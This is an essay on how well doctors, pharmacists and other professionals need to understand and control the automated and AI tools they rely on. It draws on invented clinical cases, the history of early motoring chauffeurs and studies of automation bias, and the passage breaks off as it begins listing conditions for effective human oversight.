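# How Much Professionals Need to Understand and Control the Automated Tools They Use in High-Stakes Work

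## The tool as chauffeur and the professional as operator

Doctors, pilots, lawyers and other licensed professionals hand a growing share of their work to automated tools. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, image software scores a chest X-ray, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) drafts a contract or a letter to a patient. Courts, licensing boards and clients still expect a qualified person to answer for the result. Engineers have long asked how well that person must understand the tool and how firmly they must control it, while doctors and lawyers have taken up the question more recently.

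In an invented case, a language model uses a hospital's notes to draft a discharge plan for a patient going home after a week of treatment for heart failure. The plan lists the diagnosis, medicines, follow-up appointments and symptoms that should bring the patient back. One doctor reads the draft, finds it complete and well written, and signs it. Her colleague, given the same patient and software, tells the tool which notes to use and then compares its medicine list with the ward's drug chart. The draft includes a blood-pressure tablet that the ward team stopped on the fourth day, after blood tests showed that the patient's kidney function was getting worse. He deletes the tablet, reads the rest more suspiciously, and signs. If the software had been down, he would have written the plan himself.

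The doctor who read and signed made *chauffeur use* of the tool, in which the professional, like a passenger, sets the goal and accepts the result, and the tool does everything in between. Her colleague made *operator use* of it, in which the professional directs the tool, can tell when it is going wrong, and can correct it or do without it. Both plans carry a doctor's signature, so the hospital may not be able to tell from its records which use produced which plan.

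Using a tool as a chauffeur is not in itself negligent. If the draft had been right, the patient would have lost nothing and the doctor would have gained time for someone sicker. Whether it was reasonable for her to sign depends on how often such drafts are wrong, how much harm the errors do, and whether someone else, such as a pharmacist, would have caught the error with the tablet.

Professionals move between the two uses all day, sometimes within one document, so the terms don't sort people into types either. The colleague who checked the medicine list took the kidney results straight from the laboratory's analyser, and he probably could not explain how the machine produces them. He may well have accepted the appointment dates in the draft after a glance. A rule that "doctors must stay in charge of AI" therefore means little unless it specifies the task.

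### Relatives in car-making and economics

"Chauffeur" and "operator" are not an established pair of terms, and other writers draw the line in somewhat different places. Toyota's wording comes closest. Pratt (2019), in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, described two lines of work at the Toyota Research Institute, which he led. Toyota Chauffeur replaces the human driver, and in its most ambitious form would drive anywhere, at any time, with no input from the people on board. Later that year, Toyota described the goal as driving "ultimately without human oversight or fallback responsibility", so that nobody in the car has to stand ready to take over. Toyota Guardian leaves the driver in control and steps in only when it detects a coming accident. It first warns the driver, then corrects the car's course or speed in coordination with the driver's own steering and braking. Pratt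 stressed that the driver and Guardian share control rather than switching it between them. As the driver nears the edge of a safe range of speeds and movements, the system nudges the car back, much as a fighter jet's flight computer turns the pilot's stick movements into manoeuvres the aircraft can survive.

Toyota's Chauffeur corresponds well to chauffeur use, but Guardian only loosely resembles operator use, because the person does the work and the machine monitors it. In *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, Pratt described this to Ackerman as a question of who should guard whom. He argued that machines are good at staying vigilant, while people are good at difficult situations and bad at sudden surprises. The doctor with the discharge plan is in a less comfortable position, because the machine produces the plan and the doctor has to stay vigilant.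 Toyota also envisions Guardian running alongside a Chauffeur system as a second check, with no human in the loop.

*A Better Way to Think About AI*, an essay in The Atlantic by an economist and a Google executive (Autor and Manyika, 2025), divides tools by whether the user needs expertise. Automation tools, such as dishwashers, cash machines and automatic transmissions, work as closed systems and make the user's expertise unnecessary. Collaboration tools, such as chain saws and stethoscopes, multiply the expertise a user already has but are useless or dangerous to someone who has none.

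Autor and Manyika's most interesting claim is that a failed automation tool also makes a bad collaboration tool. A designer who means to replace the expert has no reason to show the expert how uncertain the tool's answers are, or to let the expert question them. If the tool then falls short, an expert has to catch its errors without any help from it, and can only choose between the tool's answer and their own. Autor and Manyika support this with an experiment in which radiologists misjudged when to trust an AI tool, and with the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after the autopilot handed control back to a startled crew. These two cases do not establish a general rule. A tool that falls short of full automation can still help a great deal if it flags its doubtful answers or hands over work gradually. The claim is therefore more about design than about automation as such, and it is strongest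 against tools that hide their uncertainty.

The same essay concedes that a tool's design does not determine how people use it either. Experts tend to use chatbots to try out ideas and test intuitions, while novices often treat them as oracles. Because the same product is used both ways, the terms chauffeur and operator here describe the use rather than the tool. Autor and Manyika do not rank collaboration above automation in principle, and they point out that nobody should want to collaborate with a car's transmission.

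### The "chauffeur problem" of early motoring

People depended on experts they could not check long before computing. The historian Kevin Borg studied this problem among the first American car owners, and *Much of the horror of motoring is centred on the chauffeur* (Horner, 2021) summarises his account while examining the British side. Wealthy households had long employed coachmen. The employers had grown up around horses, knew roughly what a coachman was doing, and could recognise and replace a bad one. When they bought cars, they hired chauffeurs, often men with a background in workshops, and lost that ability. Chauffeurs took commissions from garages, as coachmen had from their own suppliers, but employers no longer understood the trade and feared being fooled by its jargon.

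According to Atlas Obscura's *The Insolent Chauffeurs of America's Early Automobile Era*, for which Borg gave an interview, employers and garage managers spoke of a "chauffeur problem" between 1903 and 1912. Some chauffeurs demanded a tenth of the garage's storage fee, and if the garage refused, they damaged the car and blamed the garage. An owner who knew nothing about engines could not tell sabotage from bad service. Horner adds a 1905 English case in which a chauffeur killed a four-year-old boy and drove on. The chauffeur's employer, who had not been in the car, believed his denial and offered a reward for information about the culprit.

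Horner doubts that arrogant chauffeurs were as common as the complaints suggest, since employers and humorists did most of the writing and a chauffeur who did his job well left little trace. The comparison with software is also limited, because some chauffeurs took commissions or lied to keep their jobs, and a discharge-planning tool does neither. But a professional who relies on such a tool is in a position like that of the car's owner, who could judge whether he had arrived and not much else.

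The problem faded for several reasons, each with a modern counterpart. John Lienhard writes in the University of Houston's *The Chauffeur Problem* that by the end of the First World War cars no longer needed constant repair and owners had learned to drive them. Classes helped them learn. sUAS News' *Advanced Air Mobility, BVLOS and the chauffeur problem* describes a school that a New York branch of the YMCA opened in 1904 to teach owners and chauffeurs together, which trained more than 10,000 people in ten years. Owners learned the basics of engines and maintenance, far less than an engineer knows but apparently enough to make them harder to cheat. Atlas Obscura also points to new laws and closer surveillance in garages. It is hard to tell from these accounts which of these changes did the most to reduce owners' dependence on chauffeurs.

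American licensing law of the same period also paired "chauffeur" with "operator", but in a quite different sense. In *People v. Gerhard*, the New York magistrate Freschi (1913) quoted the state's definition of a chauffeur as anyone driving "as an employee or for hire", and applied it to the part-owner of a parcel firm who drove the firm's own van. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Uniform Motor Vehicle Operators' and Chauffeurs' License Act* (1930), a model text for state legislatures, defines a chauffeur as a person whose main employment is driving, or who drives a public carrier, and an operator as anyone else in physical control of a motor vehicle. The Michigan Legislature still requires drivers to hold one licence or the other. In all these laws both the chauffeur and the operator drive the vehicle, and the distinction depends on the kind of driving, chiefly on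 whether it is done for pay.

### What levels of automation leave out

Engineers have a more established vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. At the bottom, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests one course of action and carries it out if the person approves. Somewhat higher, it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it acts and ignores the person. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that a system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a diagnostic aid might automate nearly all of the analysis but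 none of the treatment.

These scales measure the machine's share of the work but not how well the person understands it. The two doctors on the ward worked at the same level, each approving what a tool proposed, but only one of them could have explained why the plan was safe.

A similar complaint comes from the self-driving industry, which uses the levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 car is supposed to perform the whole driving task within certain conditions. Koopman points out in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that, in practice, remote staff often help such cars by answering questions such as whether a light is red or whether a stationary vehicle is a school bus. He lists six roles that people play around automated vehicles (operator, supervisor, decider, incident responder, standby and maintainer) and rejects the industry's position that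 the remote "assistants" carry no responsibility for safety. His definition of operator is narrower than the one above, covering only a person in continuous control, such as someone steering. A doctor who approves a finished plan would be closer to his decider. But even a precise list of roles describes only the job a person has, not whether a decider answers with full understanding or by reflex.

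### Kinds of tool, and some terms

Some tools are much harder to use as an operator than others. Fixed-rule automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, and a user can learn them. For example, a pharmacy system might block any dose above a set maximum. A classifier is trained on examples to assign a label or a score, such as the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia. The user sees the result but usually can't see a rule that explains it. A language-model assistant produces open-ended text, so its errors can take almost any form and often read as smoothly as the correct parts.

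Agents go further and carry out a chain of steps on their own, using other software. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's own estimates for research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. Agents inside the company completed 46 per cent of these tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March, though OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may simply have changed which tasks they delegate. Comparable products are now reaching other professions. Anthropic's Claude Duet, according to the International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* (2026), keeps working after the user closes the app and asks permission before it sends a message, pays a bill or signs a document. The user of such an agent may have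 seen none of the many steps that led to the request.

*High-stakes work* is work in which a mistake can deprive someone of life, health, liberty or livelihood and is hard to undo. Much of it calls for *professional judgement*, meaning a decision in a particular case that rules do not settle and that a qualified person must answer for. Autor and Manyika similarly describe expert decisions as consequential one-off choices with no clear right answer. The duty to answer for the choice is a separate requirement, and the one a tool cannot meet however good its choices are.

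A tool's *operating limits* are the conditions under which testing has shown it to work. Pratt advised responding to any claim of "full autonomy" in cars by asking about the area, weather, traffic and time of day, and he expected restrictions on most of them. A hospital could ask similar questions about a discharge tool, which its makers may have tested only on adults or only on notes in English.

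To *override* a tool is to replace its output or action with one's own, as the doctor did when he deleted the tablet. If the kidneys had recovered and a consultant had restarted the tablet that morning, the deletion would have been a *false override*, an override of a correct output. The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong output, often comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even against other evidence. Better tools may make the bias worse. Pratt imagined a car that needs its driver once in 200,000 miles. Many owners would never see it happen, and one who did would be wholly unprepared. Chauffeur use differs from automation bias, because a professional who has good reasons to rely on a well-tested tool within its operating limits is not biased.

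There is still room for serious disagreement about how much understanding and control a given task requires to be done safely, what must be understood and controlled, and by whom. Human experts are scarce, expensive and inconsistent, as Autor and Manyika themselves insist, and a check that takes twenty minutes or leads professionals to override the tool when it is right can leave patients worse off than no check. But only someone who knew about the patient's week on the ward would have noticed the tablet. One person doesn't need all of this knowledge, however. The doctor might know the patient, the pharmacist the drug, the hospital's test team the tool's error rate, and the manufacturer the software.

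## What a professional needs to understand about a tool

A doctor who "understands" a piece of software may know any of four things. She may know how it works inside. She may have *operational understanding*, which means knowing what the software does, the limits within which it works, how it typically fails and what its outputs mean. She may know why it produced a particular output. Or she may know medicine well enough to judge that output without the software. People can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and each kind helps with different errors.

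### Four ways to understand a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and it can kill quickly. In a hypothetical hospital, software reads every patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and blood tests once an hour, computes a score from 0 to 100, and alerts the ward when the score passes 60. At three in the morning, it alerts the ward to a woman who had a hip operation the day before.

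An engineer who understands the software's inner workings knows which data the makers trained it on, which measurements it uses and how it weighs them. She might discover that it treats an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Many alerts would then come only after a doctor had suspected sepsis and started treatment, so the software would look better in tests than it is on the ward. Nobody on the night shift could find that out. Even with this knowledge, the engineer still wouldn't know whether this woman is ill.

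A nurse with operational understanding knows that the makers tested the software mainly on medical patients, that pulse and temperature often rise after an operation without any infection, and that about one alert in five on her ward turns out to be sepsis. She also knows that beta-blockers, a common group of heart drugs, slow the pulse and can keep the score low in a patient who is very ill. When that happens, she gets no alert to question, so she has to know beforehand which patients the software tends to miss.

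The display might list the reasons for this alert beside the score, such as a pulse of 130 and a raised white-cell count. If the nurse then counts a pulse of 85 at the wrist, she has probably found a loose sensor. A display like this is good for catching wrong inputs. It is much less useful when the inputs are right but the software's conclusion is wrong, because a fast pulse and a raised white-cell count look like good reasons to suspect sepsis, even though both are also common after a hip operation.

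A doctor who knows the subject can go to the bedside, look at the wound, talk to the patient and reach her own view. She can catch errors whatever their cause, including cases the software missed, and she can carry on when the system is down. But if the software detects a real infection hours before a doctor could see any sign of it, her examination will be normal, and if she dismisses the alert, she will have made a false override.

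Research on explainable AI, which develops ways of showing people how a model reaches its results, uses some of the same divisions. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 articles with air-traffic control and similar work in mind. They concluded that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results and behaviour. They also separate global explanations, which describe what information a model uses in general, from local ones, which deal with a single output. They quote the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of explainability, which requires understandable and relevant information on how an application comes to its results. Either kind of explanation could satisfy that definition, but neither would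 tell the nurse how often the alert is wrong after surgery.

### Does answering for a decision require understanding the tool?

The argument for requiring professionals to understand their tools starts from their responsibility for their decisions. To answer for a decision, a professional must be able to assess what the tool contributed to it, and she can't do that without understanding the tool. On this argument, she can't exercise professional judgement with a tool she doesn't understand.

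It is hard to dispute that licensed professionals must currently answer for their work, although a legislature could shift some of that duty to manufacturers. Whether they must also be able to assess their tools depends on what answering for the work involves. An insurer answers for a car accident by paying, and needs no opinion on how the tool or the driver performed. Patients, courts and licensing boards expect a doctor to give reasons as well as compensation, and "the computer recommended it" is a reason only if she can explain why the recommendation deserved any weight. Similar reasoning underlies the US Food and Drug Administration's test of whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a software recommendation, and the American Bar Association's call for lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of the AI they use.

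The claim that assessing a tool requires understanding it is more doubtful, and depends heavily on what kind of understanding is meant. In the Hastings Center Report in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against the most demanding version of the claim. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible theories have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

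London concluded that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it is in much of medicine, carefully testing whether something works matters more than explaining why. If a hospital turns down the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo needless tests. He added that experienced doctors also make judgements from associations they cannot fully explain, so requiring a complete explanation would disqualify them too.

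Lithium is also a useful example for the other side. A psychiatrist who cannot say why it works still knows which patients it suits, that the effective dose is close to the toxic one, and that poor kidney function lets it build up in the blood, so she orders regular blood tests. This is operational understanding of a drug, and London asks for something similar with software. He wants regulators to limit each system to tasks it has performed accurately in testing, and developers to look for the conditions under which it fails.

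London's discussion of a pneumonia model shows why the task matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that the model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population. The records did show this, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A doctor who read the score as a measure of who needed care least could have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London replied that the score was a sound estimate of who dies under usual care, and that the mistake lay in using it to decide who needs care. A clinician who knows what the score means can avoid that mistake without inspecting the model. But someone first has to discover that the score reflects the extra care, and an inspectable model makes that easier.

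### Relying on what one cannot check

Professionals already depend on people whose work they can't check. In a 1985 article on epistemic dependence, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something because an expert has good reason to believe it, even if the person couldn't follow the expert's evidence. Scientists rely on their co-authors in this way. On this view, a doctor may rely on a laboratory result without understanding the chemistry, as long as she has good reason to trust the laboratory.

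*Computational reliabilism* applies the idea to software. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek use it to argue that researchers may believe a computer simulation's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the view to machine learning. He contrasts it with the approach of those who demand transparency, who look for the justification inside the algorithm.

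Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, name three kinds of evidence that a tool is reliable, which are technical performance, a basis in sound scientific knowledge, and scrutiny and acceptance by other experts. One of their two main examples is software that compares a suspect's voice with one recorded in connection with a crime. It produces a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the speech features are if one person speaks in both recordings than if two people do. A ratio of 100 favours the same speaker fairly strongly, and a ratio of 1 favours neither answer. The forensic expert can't explain how the software's neural network produced the ratio, but she can collect recordings of known speakers made in similar conditions, run pairs of them through the software, and measure how well it distinguishes pairs with the same speaker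 from pairs with different speakers.

Durán and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is not enough, citing a 2016 study in which Wu and Zhang reported that an algorithm could separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 90 per cent accuracy. The photographs of criminals came from law enforcement and the others from the web, so the algorithm may simply have learned to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Someone could easily have explained its outputs by pointing to the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose. Durán and colleagues reject the result mainly because no sound theory connects faces with crime, and recognising that takes knowledge of the subject.

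### Average accuracy and the single case

A professional decides one case at a time, but a tool's accuracy is an average over many cases and may be much lower for the kind she handles. Suppose the sepsis software gave the right answer for 933 of 1,000 patients in a test. It was right for 873 of the 900 patients on medical wards, or 97 per cent, but for only 60 of the 100 who had just had surgery. A surgeon who had read only that the software was 93 per cent accurate would not know that it was wrong for four in ten patients like hers.

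Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses this kind of difference to argue against reliabilism. A tool may be more reliable than doctors across the population but less reliable in a local community or among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over another. The advice to defer to whichever is more reliable then gives a doctor little help when she disagrees with a tool she can't question.

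Durán and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. *Validation* means testing a tool's performance on cases like those it will be used on, and they require it to match the case at hand. If developers have tested a voice system only on native speakers of American English, its reliability for other speakers is unknown. But the expert has to decide which features of a case matter, and Durán and colleagues accept that this judgement remains subjective. An expert who overlooks the background noise on a recording may test the software thoroughly, but on recordings without similar noise.

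So the claim that assessment requires understanding holds in a weaker form. A professional can assess an output without knowing how the tool works, but she needs to know what validation has shown, and enough about her subject to recognise whether her case resembles the cases tested. Chauffeur use can be reasonable if someone else has tested the tool and makes sure it isn't used on cases outside its operating limits. In the invented hospital, nobody had done that for surgical patients.

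### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Explaining each output should help professionals recognize when a tool is wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and software, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Much of the research on people and AI can't show whether explanations help in these ways. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers mostly measure users' perceptions, trust and attitudes. These measures are limited because a user can feel well informed while accepting a wrong answer. Experiments that plant errors and measure how people respond are more useful.

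Jabbour and colleagues published an early experiment on AI explanations in JAMA in 2023. Each clinician assessed written cases, some with recommendations from a standard AI model and others with recommendations from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

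Language models can cite sources for their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model. The physicians also judged whether the model's citations supported its answers, and they followed supported advice more readily whether or not it was correct. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent of the time with one. When the model was wrong, physicians resisted its advice 92 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and only 35 per cent of the time with one. But the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have found a source convincing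 because they already believed the answer.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that seeing a model's written reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers on physicians. The physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs from about 6 to almost 6,000, so it supports little beyond the direction of the effect. Yet the physicians tended to rate the biased answers neutral or poor. They may have noticed that something was wrong without knowing the right diagnosis.

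The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also notes that people defer to a tool more as its answers become harder to check. An explanation is therefore most likely to help if it directs the user to evidence outside the tool. The pulse reading on the sepsis screen does this, because the nurse can count the pulse herself. A fluent paragraph about why the patient probably has sepsis may give her nothing new to check.

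### Training in AI and experience in the subject

Employers often respond to these problems with a general course on AI, and the European Union's AI Act has also made staff AI literacy a legal matter. Researchers in Pakistan have run three randomised trials with physicians who had taken such training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Those with a language model scored 71.4 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The trained physicians gained a great deal from the tool but still discarded or missed some of what it got right.

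A second trial examined the effect of wrong advice. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent for the other group. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult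 the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. The trial could not measure how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. An untrained group might have done far worse or the same.

The follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested more specific help. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard set of test questions. For each case, this group was shown a numerical rating, derived from three other language models, with a coloured traffic light. It scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95 per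 cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial does not separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since a single benchmark figure cannot show which recommendations are wrong. These physicians already knew that language models make mistakes, and they apparently benefited from a sign of which recommendations to doubt. But physicians who come to rely on the light will be vulnerable to any error that the three checking models share.

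Experience in the subject offers some protection. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a study by Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A hospital that tested both groups only with correct suggestions would hardly have noticed the difference between them. Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, because they often did not use the knowledge they had to judge the images for themselves.

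### Mental models and software updates

People who work with a tool for long enough develop a sense of when to trust it, which researchers call a *mental model*. Bansal and colleagues, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), write a simple version as *m*: *x* → {T, F}. For each input *x*, such as a patient's data, the mental model *m* gives T if the user trusts the tool to get that case right and F if not. A user with a perfect mental model would know which outputs to accept without knowing how the tool works. Real users build their mental models from limited experience and make mistakes.

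An update can make a professional's accurate mental model of a tool wrong. Suppose that the sepsis software is wrong about 10 in every 100 patients, and that all 10 are recovering from surgery. The nurse has learned this and examines surgical patients herself. If she always judges them correctly, she and the software together make no errors. The makers then release a version that is wrong about only 5 in every 100 patients, but all 5 are on dialysis. The nurse still trusts the software for dialysis patients because the old version was right about them. Although the software's error rate has halved, she and the software together now make 5 errors in every 100 patients, and patients are worse off until she learns the new pattern.

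Hatherley reports that Bansal and colleagues found steep drops of this kind in experiments, followed by a recovery as users adjusted. In a hospital, the adjustment period could harm people. He uses the term *update opacity* for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. A doctor might enter identical findings for two patients, before and after an update, and receive different diagnoses, and the newer one is not necessarily better. She might also get different answers from the same product in two hospitals that have each retrained it on their own patients. Airline pilots faced a related problem when Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 MAX without describing it in their manuals.

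This weakens the comparison with aspirin, which does not change between one prescription and the next. Freezing the software does not solve the problem, because its accuracy can fall even if nobody changes it. Hatherley gives the example of a hospital that replaces its records system, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. In another example, a celebrity's rare illness prompts many more people to seek care for that condition, so the mix of patients no longer matches the model's training data.

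Bansal and colleagues propose that developers make updates compatible with what users have learned to expect. In the example above, that would mean avoiding new errors among the dialysis patients. Hatherley also discusses regular reports on how a model has changed, and explanations that compare the old version's reasoning with the new one's. He warns that all these remedies have significant limitations or risks. For instance, a developer who puts compatibility first may have to hold back a version that is more accurate overall.

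### Reading about a tool and practising with it

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of giving new users a first mental model of a software agent, in an experiment with 60 people. In a computer game, each participant flew one aircraft and the agent flew another, and together they had four minutes to identify targets and hostile weapons. Participants could leave the agent on automatic, set its priorities or steer it directly. One group read a six-page document on the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another had a practice round with the agent, and a control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

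The preparation changed how people played but not how well they scored. Average scores were 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the control group. In a three-question quiz on what the agent would do next, both prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the control group 1.50, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the prepared groups were more likely to send the agent to identify weapons, which made sense because its aircraft withstood more damage. The control group adopted the same tactic in later rounds.

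Reading and practice also had different side effects. The readers used the automatic setting least, steered the agent by hand most, and tended to leave all the dangerous tasks to it. That kept their scores steady, but many of them missed the bonus for finishing early as a result. Several needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Those who had practised were more willing to try the automatic setting, but they reported more effort, more frustration and a weaker grasp of the agent's internal processes. Most participants found the formulas behind the agent's priorities too complicated to use during play. They valued knowing how it chose targets and what it did better or worse than they did.

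Bowers and colleagues expected people with experience of AI and machine learning to do better on the quiz. Among participants who had read the document or practised, those with experience averaged 1.45 correct answers and those without averaged 2.11. In the control group, the experienced participants did better, averaging 1.69 against 1.14. Bowers and colleagues call the overall trend weak, and suggest that the experienced participants had assumptions about how such agents behave that did not fit this one. The participants were university students and staff, nearly all of whom had played video games regularly at some time, and three quiz questions are a limited measure of understanding, but the result is a reason not to assume that someone who knows about AI knows how a particular tool will behave. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured training and free experimentation,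 which seems sensible given what each group lacked.

### What operational understanding contains

A professional who has operational understanding of a tool such as the sepsis alert knows:

- what the output refers to, for example the risk of death under usual care and not the need for care;
- which data the tool uses, how recent they are, and what it does when some are missing;
- the operating limits, including the kinds of patient and ward on which someone has validated it;
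- what a score or an alert means in numbers, such as how many alerts in a hundred are right, and how much reassurance the absence of an alert gives;
- the typical failures, in both directions, and the cases in which they tend to occur;
- which evidence from outside the tool could confirm or contradict an output, and how long it takes to get;
- which version is running, what the last update changed, and which familiar failures may no longer apply;
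- what to do, and whom to call, when the tool fails or someone switches it off.

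## What counts as control over a tool

A professional can understand a tool well and still be unable to change what it does. In a hypothetical pharmacy service, software reads the record of each patient who requests a repeat prescription and proposes to renew the drug, change the dose or refuse the request. A pharmacist approves or rejects each proposal. She has operational understanding of the software and knows, for instance, that it misses blood tests done at other hospitals. Whether she also controls it depends on what she can do with that knowledge and how soon she can do it.

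### Eight points of control

The reject button is only one of the places where someone could change what this software does.

| Point of control | Example in the pharmacy | Information needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the tool | Keep children's prescriptions away from it | Its operating limits, and how good the alternative is | Recognising a case outside the limits |
| What to feed it | Add a missing blood test | Which data it reads, and how old they are | Spotting missing or wrong data |
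| Which limits and permissions to set | Let it renew drugs but never raise a dose | Every action open to it, and the harm each could do | Foreseeing harmful actions |
| What to inspect during the work | Look at the kidney results it used | Interim results and a record of its steps | Knowing which steps tend to go wrong |
| When to interrupt | Halt all renewals of a recalled drug | An early warning, and what a halt leaves half done | Deciding under time pressure |
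| How to override | Write a different dose | Evidence from outside the tool | Doing that part of the job oneself |
| How to undo | Cancel a prescription before the patient collects it | What the tool has done, and how long it stays reversible | Tracing and repairing the consequences |
| What to fall back on | Process requests by hand | Who is on duty, and how many requests they can handle | Working without the tool at a safe speed |

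The pharmacist may control very few of these points. Probably a manager chose the software and the IT department set its permissions. Her knowledge about the missing blood tests would be most useful before the software runs, when she could add the results. If the service shows her only finished proposals, she has to use that knowledge to override them one at a time. She can cancel a prescription on the computer only until the patient collects the tablets. After that, she has to telephone the patient.

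### Effective and nominal control

*Effective control* is control that a person can exercise in time, with enough information to use it well. *Nominal control* is a formal power to intervene that the person cannot use in practice. A person can have both over the same tool.

Suppose the software sends the pharmacist 40 proposals an hour, which leaves her 90 seconds for each. To check one properly, she has to open the patient's record, find the latest kidney tests and look through the patient's other drugs, which takes 4 minutes. She can therefore check only 15 of the 40. She is allowed to reject the other 25, but she cannot tell which ones she should reject, so she has control over them in name only.

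The calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the time she needs to act on what she finds. If one check in five leads to a five-minute call to the patient's doctor, the average check takes 5 minutes and she completes only 12 an hour. Checking all 40 would then take 200 minutes of work per hour, so the service would need four pharmacists instead of one. A manager could fairly object that this would cancel most of the savings the service bought the software to achieve.

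An easier remedy is to choose the 15 well. If she picks them at random, she will see on average 37.5 per cent of the wrong proposals. The service could instead send her every proposal that involves a drug cleared by the kidneys or a patient treated at another hospital, the two kinds of case where she knows the software is weak. That might catch far more of the errors, but her control over the remaining 25 would depend on the selection rule. Someone would have to test the rule by regularly checking a sample of the proposals it did not select.

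A pharmacist with ninety seconds to review a prescription can still notice a dose ten times too high. The pharmacist's control can therefore be effective against gross errors but only nominal against errors that the full record would be needed to reveal. If a service tells patients that "a pharmacist reviews every prescription," they can't know whether the review covers the full record.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

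A reviewer needs more than time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

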